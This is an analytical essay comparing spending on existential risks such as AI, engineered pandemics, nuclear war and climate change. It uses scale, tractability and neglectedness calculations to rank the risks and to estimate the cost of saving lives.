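In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI recommends that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI development, and judges the other paths it examines unacceptably risky. A halt would also delay whatever protection AI could provide against other risks. In Ord's table, those other risks add up to about 9% per century. If safe, advanced AI would halve them, each year without it adds about 0.045 percentage points of risk, and a ten-year delay adds about 0.45 points. On these numbers, the ten-year delay would reduce total existential risk if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.5%.

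That calculation leaves out the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end in those ten years. These benefits matter more to someone who counts only people now alive. The calculation also assumes that researchers would use the time to make AI safer and that every developer would stop. If only the most careful developers stopped, the others could take the lead, and the delay might increase the risk from AI.

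## How neglect is measured and what the figures show

Anyone who prevents a pandemic or deflects an asteroid protects everybody, including people who paid nothing and people who are not yet born. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Markets and governments usually provide too little of it because each firm or government can hope somebody else will pay.

### Why these risks get too little effort

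The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If it spent $10 billion on a programme that prevented $100 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over the world's population, Americans would get $4 billion of the benefit and lose $6 billion overall, while the world as a whole would gain $90 billion. The programme would have to prevent $250 billion of damage worldwide for Americans to break even. Every other country faces a similar trade-off, and each does best if the others pay. 80,000 Hours compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone follows their own interest and ends up worse off.

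Counting later generations makes the American share even smaller. If the future holds only six more populations of today's size, Americans now alive get about 0.6% of the benefit of preventing extinction. If it holds Sagan's 500 trillion people, they get less than a millionth. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary* (2019) points out that these future people can neither vote nor pay the present generation for protection.

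This can't be the whole explanation, though. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. Many US government agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, according to 80,000 Hours, so that reduction would be worth at least $340 billion to the United States alone. A government that believed in even a small risk of extinction would have good reason to spend a lot on reducing it without waiting for other countries.

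Governments may not believe in these risks or think about them. Founders Pledge argues that voters and politicians overlook disasters that are unlikely and have never happened before. People also react much the same to a problem that kills 1 million people as to one that kills 100 million, a bias psychologists call scope insensitivity. In most countries, no agency is tasked with handling these risks. 80,000 Hours has heard that senior British officials want to act but find it hard to look beyond the news and the next election. Even public health, which exists to protect whole populations, mostly does not address such risks, according to *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in BMJ Global Health.

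These explanations fit some risks better than others. A country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with the whole world, yet climate change attracts far more money than any other risk on the usual lists. One reason is that most climate spending also buys the spender something, such as a car or cheap electricity. A food reserve for a volcanic winter gives its owner nothing until the disaster happens. The search for asteroids is an exception for different reasons. The United States pays for much of it, partly because it is cheap and partly because Congress gave NASA the job.

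### What to decide before counting

Nobody keeps accounts of spending on existential risk, so anyone measuring how neglected a risk is has to decide what to count. For pandemics, the answer depends heavily on that choice.

**Targeted or incidental spending.** The world spent about $130 billion on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of this would do little against the worst pandemics. Some of it, for example, pays for vaccines against known diseases or for protection against anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, estimated the spending that matters for catastrophic pandemics at $1 billion to $10 billion. 80,000 Hours thinks that the measures most likely to help in the worst cases receive less than $100 million. The largest of these figures is more than 1,000 times the smallest because they count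 different kinds of spending. Ordinary hospitals would treat the victims of an engineered virus, so excluding their budgets entirely makes the problem look more neglected than it is, but including them in full would make almost any disease look well funded.

Neglect can be measured by total spending or by philanthropic spending alone. Philanthropists gave about $1 billion of the $130 billion, which is less than 1%. The philanthropic figure matters to a donor who wants to fund work that governments avoid, but it is a poor guide to neglect where governments already fund the same work.

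In an older guide, 80,000 Hours put spending on extreme pandemics at $1 billion a year but found only a handful of experts who specialised in designer pandemics. Spending and staff numbers can differ this much because a vaccine factory costs far more than a treaty negotiation. Counting people is a better way to measure neglect in research, while counting money is better for equipment.

Neglect can be measured by present resources or by expected ones. Someone choosing a career needs to know how many others will work on the problem over the next few decades. Suppose there is a 20% chance that another bad pandemic soon raises spending on the worst cases from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Expected spending is then $28 billion a year, nearly three times the present amount. But money that arrives after a disaster cannot prevent it, so if governments would react only once millions of people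 had died, the higher figure overstates what would be available to prevent a disaster from which humanity could not recover.

### The latest figures

The table gives yearly spending on six risks. The amounts for asteroids and volcanoes are only orders of magnitude, and each covers spending by a single American agency in the mid-2020s. A dash means there is no usable estimate.

| Risk | All related spending | Spending on the worst cases | Philanthropy |
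|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $2.06 trillion (2025, preliminary) | – | $11.7–18.4 billion (2024, cutting emissions only) |
| Nuclear security | $10 billion or more | $1–10 billion | $27 million (2021) |
| Pandemics | $130 billion (2024) | Under $10 billion | $1 billion |
| AI safety | – | Up to $1 billion | – |
| Planetary defence (finding and deflecting asteroids) | Low hundreds of millions (NASA) | – | – |
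| Volcanic risk | Tens of millions (US Geological Survey) | – | – |

Most of the money counted for volcanoes goes to monitoring American ones rather than to feeding the world after a super-eruption. Volcanoes therefore look more neglected than asteroids, even though super-eruptions are far more common than large impacts.

80,000 Hours' figure of $1.6 trillion for all climate finance is out of date. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at $1.6 trillion in 2022 and over $2 trillion in 2024. The researchers, from the Climate Policy Initiative, count public and private money, including loans. Households invested $333 billion in things like electric cars, heat pumps and small solar panels. The count covers total investment costs, so a family that buys an electric car probably adds its full price to the total, even if it would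 otherwise have bought a petrol one.

Abraham and colleagues estimate that the problem requires at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about three times the present $2 trillion. But a risk can be badly underfunded without being neglected in the sense that matters to a new donor, because a million dollars adds very little to two trillion.

The 80,000 Hours figure for climate philanthropy, $6 billion to $10 billion, also looks low. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024. The previous edition, *Funding trends 2024* (2025), estimated $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion for 2023. Foundations alone gave $6 billion in 2024, according to Helen Mountford in a conversation published by the Packard Foundation, so counting individual donors may explain much of the gap.

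The 80,000 Hours figure of about 1,000 people in AI alignment and control relies on a 2025 count by Stephen McAleese, who found about 600 in technical AI safety research and 500 in nontechnical work. The relevant figure for the technical problem alone is therefore about 600.

### Nuclear security and the weapons treaties

The older 80,000 Hours guide estimated that the world probably spent $10 billion a year or more on preventing nuclear war. It lowered this estimate to between $1 billion and $10 billion because much of the money protects only one country or goes toward stopping the spread of weapons. The American government alone has recently spent over $2 billion a year on non-proliferation. This work makes it harder for terrorists and new nuclear states to get weapons, but does little to prevent a war between countries that already have thousands of warheads.

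Philanthropic funding is tiny by comparison. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants. They rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell by two thirds to $27.2 million in 2021.

People often connect the decline with the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from the field. The foundation gave roughly $100 million to nuclear work from 2015 to 2020, then announced in 2021 that it would leave after a final three-year round of about $30 million. Its board had aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the board saw significant evidence that its grantees had made a difference, but no longer saw a way to reach that goal.

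MacArthur's departure cannot explain most of the fall, because the total had already dropped to $33.5 million in 2020. Large multi-year grants may also have inflated the totals for 2017 and 2018. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts the foundation's grants at around $20 million a year, but Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because new funders such as Longview had arrived. She still considered the field highly neglected.

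If all nuclear philanthropy disappeared, total spending, estimated at $1 billion to $10 billion, would fall by between 0.3% and 3%. The damage could be greater than these percentages suggest, because donors fund independent experts who can criticise their own government's nuclear policy, and defence ministries have little reason to fund such experts.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, has even less money. Its regular budget has been roughly $2 million a year. Some governments pay for extra work. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the European Union has given over 14 million euros since 2006. That averages about 700,000 euros a year. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* (2026) lists a grant of $4.5 million over three years, which is large by the treaty's standards, to help countries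 in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific join the Convention and carry it out.

In 2026, member states negotiated over a larger support unit. They agreed on a paragraph about its wider role but left the number of new staff blank (CBW Events, 2026). The unit's budget shows how little member states have been willing to pay for the one body that serves all of them. It does not measure everything countries do against biological weapons, because police, intelligence agencies and laboratory inspectors also work on the problem.

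### How quickly neglect can change

In the older 80,000 Hours table, AI safety research received about $10 million a year, based on an estimate for 2017. The organisation's 2026 guide puts the figure at $1 billion, but the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. The new one is a deliberately high estimate of all investment in AI alignment and control, while the old one covered research.

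Judging by staff numbers, technical safety research has probably grown closer to 30 times than 100. About 20 people worked on it full-time when 80,000 Hours wrote the older guide, and McAleese's count of 600 is 30 times as many. The old figures work out at $500,000 per person, and at that rate 600 people would cost $300 million.

The figure for extreme pandemics also seems to have grown, from $1 billion to $10 billion, but this could be entirely due to a change in what was counted. The notes to the older table gave both a narrow count of $1 billion, which the table used, and a broad count of $10 billion or more. The older table gave over $300 billion for climate change. Much of the increase since then is real, because Abraham and colleagues' own series doubled between 2020 and 2025, but its annual growth slowed from 30% in 2021 to an estimated 2.5% in 2025.

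Someone who chose to work on AI safety in 2017 because almost nobody else did would need a different reason now. The older guide said its writers might switch to another issue if these risks received a hundred times more resources, which they thought was a long way off. Resources for AI safety have already grown that much by their own high estimate, but the condition covered all the risks together, and resources for most of the others have grown far less.

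### Attention to AI and work on AI safety

AI is constantly in the news in 2026, but much of the public discussion is about jobs, schools and share prices. A person can follow it every day without coming across anyone who works on keeping AI systems under control, so AI's risks may still be neglected despite the coverage.

The safety effort looks smaller when measured in money than in people. 80,000 Hours says that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in more powerful AI. If the amount is $200 billion, spending on safety is at most 0.5% of that. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI, so the 600 technical safety researchers are equivalent to at least 6% of them. The percentages differ mainly because most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Comparing staff is probably fairer for research, although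 safety researchers also need computing power, which companies may be reluctant to give them.

It is also unclear who counts as a safety researcher. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for weapons both protects the public and improves a commercial product. Counting everyone with such a job would raise the total considerably, but many of them work on problems that would not matter much if humans lost control of AI.

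A single total for AI also doesn't show how much the number of people working on each risk varies. 80,000 Hours believes that only tens of people focus on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, and that a handful study how to treat digital minds that might be sentient. The risk of a permanent dictatorship could therefore be very neglected even if research on loss of control were well funded. Attention to these risks could quickly reduce their neglect if it led to new laws or grants, and it is one reason to expect more safety work in the future.

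### Comparing risks on equal terms

Critics can object that advocates count spending narrowly for the causes they favour and broadly for the rest, which makes their own causes look neglected. The 80,000 Hours guide gives some grounds for this objection. It compares $1.6 trillion of climate finance, which includes the price of family cars, with less than $10 billion for pandemics, which leaves out more than nine tenths of the money spent on outbreaks. On those figures, climate change receives over 160 times as much. The table repeats the comparison with matching rules for what counts as spending, using climate figures for 2024.

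| What counts | Climate change | Pandemics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finance against worst-case spending | $1.6 trillion | Under $10 billion | Over 160 |
| All related spending | $2 trillion | $130 billion | 15 |
| Philanthropy | $11.7–18.4 billion | $1 billion | 12–18 |
| Public money, including loans | $750 billion | $130 billion | 6 |
| Grants against all outbreak spending | $134 billion | $130 billion | 1 |

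The $750 billion is the sum of contributions from governments, public banks and state-owned companies in Abraham and colleagues' figures. Most of the $130 billion for outbreaks also comes from governments.

Pandemics still receive less than climate change in every row except the last, where the two are almost equal. That row probably understates the advocates' case, because governments also support clean energy through cheap loans and tax breaks, which do not appear as grants. 80,000 Hours is more careful elsewhere in the same guide, where its chart of spending leaves out most private climate finance and uses high estimates for pandemics and AI. The chart gives $100 billion for climate change and $10 billion for pandemics. In the notes, 80,000 Hours claims only that catastrophic pandemics are at least five times as neglected as climate change, and nearly all the rows support that.

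Pandemic spending can also fairly be filtered more strictly than climate spending. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air makes both moderate and extreme warming a little less likely, so most money for cutting emissions also helps against the worst case. But a flu vaccine or a stock of anthrax drugs would do almost nothing against a new engineered virus. The broad count of climate spending is therefore less misleading than it looks, though it should include only the extra cost of an electric car over a comparable petrol car, not its full price.

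## How size and neglect combine into a ranking

A donor with a million dollars to spend on existential risk needs to know how much the money would reduce each risk. A large risk may already attract so much funding that another million makes no visible difference, while a smaller one may have almost no funding. The usual method of ranking risks combines size and neglect in a single formula.

### The formula

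According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

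Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per dollar. The share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel.

Suppose a 10% risk receives $1 billion a year. Solving 1% of the problem would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If 1% more money would solve 0.1% of the problem, an extra $10 million, which is 1% of the budget, would lower the risk by 0.01 points. If the budget were already $100 billion, the same $10 million would lower it by only 0.0001 points.

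The equation is true by definition. It helps only if the three terms are easier to estimate than the answer, and tractability usually isn't. Most rankings therefore add an assumption, which is that each doubling of spending removes the same share, T, of a risk R. If current spending is S dollars, one extra dollar removes

R × T × log₂(1 + 1/S) ≈ 1.44 × R × T / S

The 1.44 is the same for every risk, so the order depends only on R × T / S.

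80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defends this assumption by arguing that people take the best opportunities first, which leaves harder ones for later funding. Uncertainty about difficulty produces the same pattern. Suppose a solution will cost between $10 million and $10 billion, and each doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to achieve it. There are about ten doublings, so each has about a 10% chance of success.

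A forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses that 10% as its baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and few solvable problems seem that hard. Problems ten times more tractable are also rare, since a single doubling would solve them completely. If this is right, treating problems as equally tractable will seldom distort a comparison by more than a factor of 100, though an error that large would exceed several of the gaps below.

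### Two rankings from the same spending figures

The table treats the risks as equally tractable and divides each risk's probability by yearly spending on it. The spending figures are rough. 80,000 Hours gives $1 billion for AI alignment and control and $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics, both high estimates. Its $100 billion for climate change is low because it leaves out most private finance. Counting all $2 trillion of climate finance would divide the climate change score by 20. For nuclear security, the table uses $10 billion, the top of a range that starts at $1 billion, because the pandemic figure is also at the top of its range. Ord's probabilities are for existential catastrophe within a century, while the superforecasters' are for extinction by 2100.

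| Risk | Yearly spending | Ord's probability | Points per $1 billion (Ord) | Superforecasters' probability | Points per $1 billion (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1 billion | 10% | 10 | 0.38% | 0.38 |
| Engineered pandemics | $10 billion | 3.3% | 0.33 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.074% | 0.0074 |
| Climate change | $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.001 | No estimate | – |

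The points are percentage points of risk divided by the billions now spent on reducing it. They are useful only for comparing risks, since an extra billion would not remove that much risk.

AI comes first in both rankings. Adding neglect to Ord's probabilities changes the order only by breaking the tie between nuclear war and climate change. Neglect mainly widens the gaps between risks. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as great a risk as climate change, but once neglect is included, the next dollar does 10,000 times as much good if spent on reducing AI risk instead of climate risk.

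The superforecasters were not asked separately about climate change, but their other answers suggest an upper limit on its risk. Their estimates for particular causes add up to 0.53 percentage points less than their 1% total. If climate change accounted for all of that difference, it would score 0.0053, just below nuclear war and above engineered pandemics. It would rank last if its probability of causing extinction were under 0.1%, which seems likely because it is hard to find a way that warming could cause extinction.

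80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. Few gaps in the table reach a factor of 100. On Ord's numbers, AI is clearly ahead of nuclear war and climate change, but its 30-fold lead over engineered pandemics is a close call. On the superforecasters' numbers, its 51-fold lead over nuclear war also falls short of a factor of 100. 80,000 Hours doubts that any problem is 10,000 times as pressing as another, because a very high score may reflect a mistake and work on a seemingly minor problem can turn out to be unexpectedly useful.

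The ranking also applies only to the next dollar. On Ord's numbers, AI would fall to the same rank as engineered pandemics if spending on it rose to $30 billion a year and nothing else changed. Under the formula's assumptions, a fixed budget is best divided in proportion to R × T. Spending in the four rows adds up to $121 billion. Divided this way, about $89 billion would go to AI, $30 billion to engineered pandemics, and $0.9 billion each to nuclear war and climate change. Almost nobody would want to spend so little on climate change, because most of the harm that climate spending prevents is not existential.

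### Engineered pandemics against nuclear war

The ranking of engineered pandemics and nuclear war depends on whose estimates are used. Engineered pandemics are 33 times as high a priority as nuclear war on Ord's estimates, but nuclear war is about seven times as high a priority on the superforecasters'. The two sources nearly agree about nuclear war, so the reversal comes from their disagreement over what an engineered pathogen could do.

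The order could also change with the spending figures, because spending on nuclear security and on pandemics could each be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion. If nuclear security received only $1 billion and pandemics $10 billion, pandemics would still rank ahead by a factor of three on Ord's numbers. If spending were reversed, pandemics would also rank slightly ahead on the superforecasters' numbers. The tournament's experts gave 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war, which puts the two nearly level when spending is equal.

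Donors give about $1 billion for pandemics and gave $27 million for nuclear issues in 2021. If only this money is counted, nuclear war scores 3.7 on Ord's probabilities and pandemics score 3.3. This comparison makes pandemics score too low relative to nuclear war, because the $1 billion covers outbreaks of every kind.

AI's first place is also less secure than the table suggests. If the table counted only spending on the measures most likely to help in the worst pandemics (under $100 million a year) and on technical AI safety research (about $300 million a year), AI and engineered pandemics would both score about 33 using Ord's probabilities. Using the superforecasters' probabilities, AI would still score about 13 times as high as engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours describes its top three problems as nearly tied: loss of control of AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics.

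### How risks combine

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, one of 10% and one of 90%. It survives only if it escapes both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90%, while removing the 90% risk lowers it by 81 points, to 10%.

The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller one but 81 times as valuable to remove, because escaping one disaster achieves little if another will probably happen anyway. For two independent risks a and b, the gain from removing a is

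a × (1 − b)

Removing both risks saves 91 points, nine more than the sum of the separate gains of 1 and 81. Once the larger risk is gone, removing the smaller one saves ten points instead of one. Progress on a dominant risk therefore makes work on the others more valuable.

Removing one risk helps only if humanity survives the others, but this matters little when all the risks are small. On Ord's numbers, the risk from AI is 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and removing it would lower the total risk 111 times as much. A superforecaster who puts the total at 1% can simply add the risks together. The effect is much larger for pessimists. Someone who gives AI a 95% chance of killing everyone would expect removing Ord's nuclear risk to lower the total by only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the 0.1 points Ord assigns to nuclear war.

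The calculation ignores timing. If a nuclear war would otherwise happen in 2040 and an AI catastrophe in 2070, preventing the war gives everyone 30 more years. Those years matter a lot to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, and they might also be enough time to find a way to prevent the AI catastrophe.

### Great-power war and other risk factors

A war between great powers has no row in Ord's table, because much of the existential danger from such a war would come through other hazards. The fighting could turn nuclear, a losing government might develop a biological weapon, and every side would have reasons to use AI systems before testing them properly. Advances in AI could also make war more likely. 80,000 Hours suggests that Russia might threaten to attack first if it thought AI was about to give the United States a permanent lead.

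To see how large a risk factor could be, suppose that a great-power war has a 20% chance of happening this century and would raise every existential risk by half. (Both numbers are invented.) Ord's total of 1 in 6 already averages over futures with and without such a war. If x is the total risk without one, then

0.8 × x + 0.2 × 1.5 × x = 16.7%

This gives x = 15.2%, so ruling out great-power war would remove 1.5 percentage points of risk. That is 15 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war and a little under half his estimate for engineered pandemics.

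Dividing by spending is harder because it is unclear which spending counts. If diplomats and peace researchers spend $10 billion a year on preventing such wars, the score is 0.15, far above the score for nuclear war on Ord's numbers. Governments would say their armies also deter war. Counting $1 trillion of military spending would cut the score to 0.0015, close to that of climate change. 80,000 Hours puts great-power conflict in the group just below its top three problems, which seems reasonable, though nobody can calculate its place with any confidence.

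Climate change can also be a risk factor, meaning that it raises the risk from other hazards. If it added 0.3 percentage points to Ord's total this way, its score would rise to 0.004, still below nuclear war's. A ranking can include risk factors as extra rows, as long as nobody adds them to the total, because the other rows may already count some of the same risk. For example, part of Ord's 10% for AI may come from futures in which a war has made companies careless.

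Some work helps against several hazards. 80,000 Hours suggests improving how governments make decisions, strengthening international cooperation, and building shelters. Shelters would help after a pandemic, an impact or a nuclear winter, but not against hostile AI. Such broad work becomes more attractive the less one knows about each risk. Someone unsure whether Ord or the superforecasters are right about engineered pathogens, for instance, could fund food production that works without sunlight or better contact between rival governments. But work can also be too broad. Better education might make societies wiser, but the United States alone already spends well over $1 trillion a year on it, so an extra million would do very little to reduce existential risk.

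### When neglect is a bad guide

Neglect alone is no reason to work on a problem. Hardly anyone works on teleportation, but the laws of physics may forbid it and nobody knows where to begin. A commenter on the forum post about tractability reports finding no organisations that worked on adaptation to extreme heat, so there was nowhere to send the money. The forum user tlevin argues in *tlevin's quick takes* that neglectedness is only a rough guide to tractability and that people should look directly at what extra money would achieve. Organisations often spend their existing money badly, so a crowded field may still have excellent opportunities left.

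80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when other people stay away for bad reasons, such as not valuing the result. Someone who cares about future generations ten times as much as the average person should expect to find opportunities about ten times as good by their own standards. Governments also have a reason to spend too little on existential risks, since most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born. A lack of government money is therefore weak evidence that nothing would work.

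Concrete projects are better evidence of tractability. Engineered pandemics look tractable because respirators and checks on DNA orders would plainly help against many pathogens. For AI, 80,000 Hours reports radical disagreement over what needs doing, though it thinks many research projects would probably help at least a little. If the assumption of equal tractability is wrong, it probably overstates how tractable AI risk is. On Ord's numbers, AI would lose first place if doubling spending on it removed less than a thirtieth as large a share of the risk as doubling spending on pandemics would. That difference is large, but within the factor of 100 that the forum post allows.

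Returns can rise as spending on a problem grows. The first million dollars spent on a Covid vaccine could never have been enough to make and deliver billions of doses. Another commenter under the same post points out that raising spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a much better chance of solving the problem than raising it from $1 million to $2 million. Feng argues that money does more in a well-known field like solar power than spread over obscure ones, because large investments make panels cheaper and speed up their adoption worldwide.

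The formula needs a different value of T at each level of spending to handle such cases. A later version by MacAskill and two colleagues replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which also works for constant and rising returns. With constant returns, past spending doesn't matter. Clearing a heap of rubbish, for example, costs about the same per tonne from start to finish. If a dollar removed the same share of every risk however much others had spent, the ranking would follow probability alone, and AI would still lead on both sets of numbers. Rising returns would raise the priority of climate change further, but on Ord's numbers the next climate dollar would have to be 10,000 times as effective as the formula implies to match the next AI dollar.

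Even when returns increase with total spending, small early sums can be worthwhile if they persuade others to provide the rest. This mattered less for the Covid vaccine, since governments were going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the first donors did.

The first people to study a new risk may find that it is much easier to reduce than anyone thought, or that it isn't a risk at all. Either discovery can redirect a lot of later funding. These researchers can also train their successors, as the 20 or so full-time AI safety researchers of 2017 could. But they have nobody to learn from, and they may prepare for a technology that turns out differently. Early work looks best when it can cheaply prevent a dangerous technology before anyone has invested in it, as with mirror bacteria.

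Current spending can also make a risk look more neglected than it is if much more money is coming. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 forum post on back-of-the-envelope calculations of this kind, warns that a problem gaining attention will probably receive much more investment later. According to the post, past spending matters too. The table uses one year's budget for every risk, although governments have paid for nuclear security for decades and most of the money for AI safety is recent. Counting past spending would raise AI further above nuclear war, while counting expected future spending might bring it back down.

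The same post describes how to make almost any cause look better by widening its definition. Someone could add enormous, neglected and nearly hopeless problems to the cause, so that solving all of it would be worth 1,000 times as much. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the wider cause looks ten times as good, even though the money would fund the same work. "Making AI go well" is open to this abuse because it could include anything from preventing a takeover to dividing up the galaxies fairly.

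The remedy is to count the same problem in every term. The terms in the AI row match fairly well, since Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI and the $1 billion is for alignment and control. Those in the nuclear row match badly, because much of the $10 billion goes towards keeping weapons from terrorists and new nuclear states. If only a tenth of the money reduces the risk of a war between existing powers, nuclear war's score rises tenfold, though it would still be below that of engineered pandemics on Ord's numbers.

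Low spending can give a small risk a high score. Ord gives super-eruptions a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If spending on them were $30 million a year, they would score 0.33, the same as engineered pandemics. But that spending figure covers only one American agency, and the score assumes that all risks are equally tractable, which is a poor assumption here because nobody can stop an eruption. Food reserves and resilient foods would help, but then spending on those should count too.

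### The cost of saving people now alive

Published estimates of the cost of saving a life by reducing existential risk differ by a factor of more than 1,000. 80,000 Hours suggests that $100 billion could reduce the risk over the next century by more than one percentage point. With 10 billion people alive, a one-point reduction is equivalent to saving 100 million lives, at $1,000 each. Greg Lewis's more detailed estimate, as reported by 80,000 Hours, averages $9,200 per year of life, or about $300,000 per life. He assumed a 1% total risk of extinction this century, but 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is several times higher. It also thinks the next billion dollars would reduce risk by more than he assumed if spent on the most neglected risks, and would not be surprised if that billion saved lives for less than $100 each.

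The formula gives a way to check these numbers. Suppose that doubling the spending on a risk for a century removes 10% of the risk. For AI, that would take an extra $100 billion and, using Ord's probability, reduce the risk by one percentage point, which is also what 80,000 Hours assumed. The same calculation gives very different results for the other risks.

| Risk | Cost of doubling for a century | Cost per life, Ord | Cost per life, superforecasters |
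|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $100 billion | $1,000 | $26,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1 trillion | $30,000 | $10 million |
| Nuclear war | $1 trillion | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Climate change | $10 trillion | $10 million | – |

For comparison, GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. Only work on AI would save a life for less, and only if we use Ord's probability. At $26,000 per life, work on AI would still cost far less than the $1 million or more that many US agencies will pay to save a life, but malaria charities would save more people now alive for the same money.

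Every cost in the table depends on the assumed 10%. If a doubling removed only 1% of the risk from AI, the cost on Ord's number would be $10,000 per life. If the dangerous period for AI lasted only 20 years, 20 years of extra spending might achieve the same reduction at a fifth of the cost. Ord's probabilities also include collapses and lock-ins with many survivors, so the Ord column makes saving lives look cheaper than it would be. 80,000 Hours concedes that its figure is an informed guess, while GiveWell's is far better researched.

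For the other three risks, the table leaves out most of the people prevention would save, because most nuclear wars, pandemics and climate disasters would leave survivors. In a world of 10 billion people, the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe means at least 40 million expected deaths. If doubling the nuclear security budget prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would cost at most $250,000 per life saved, less than a fifth of the figure in the table.
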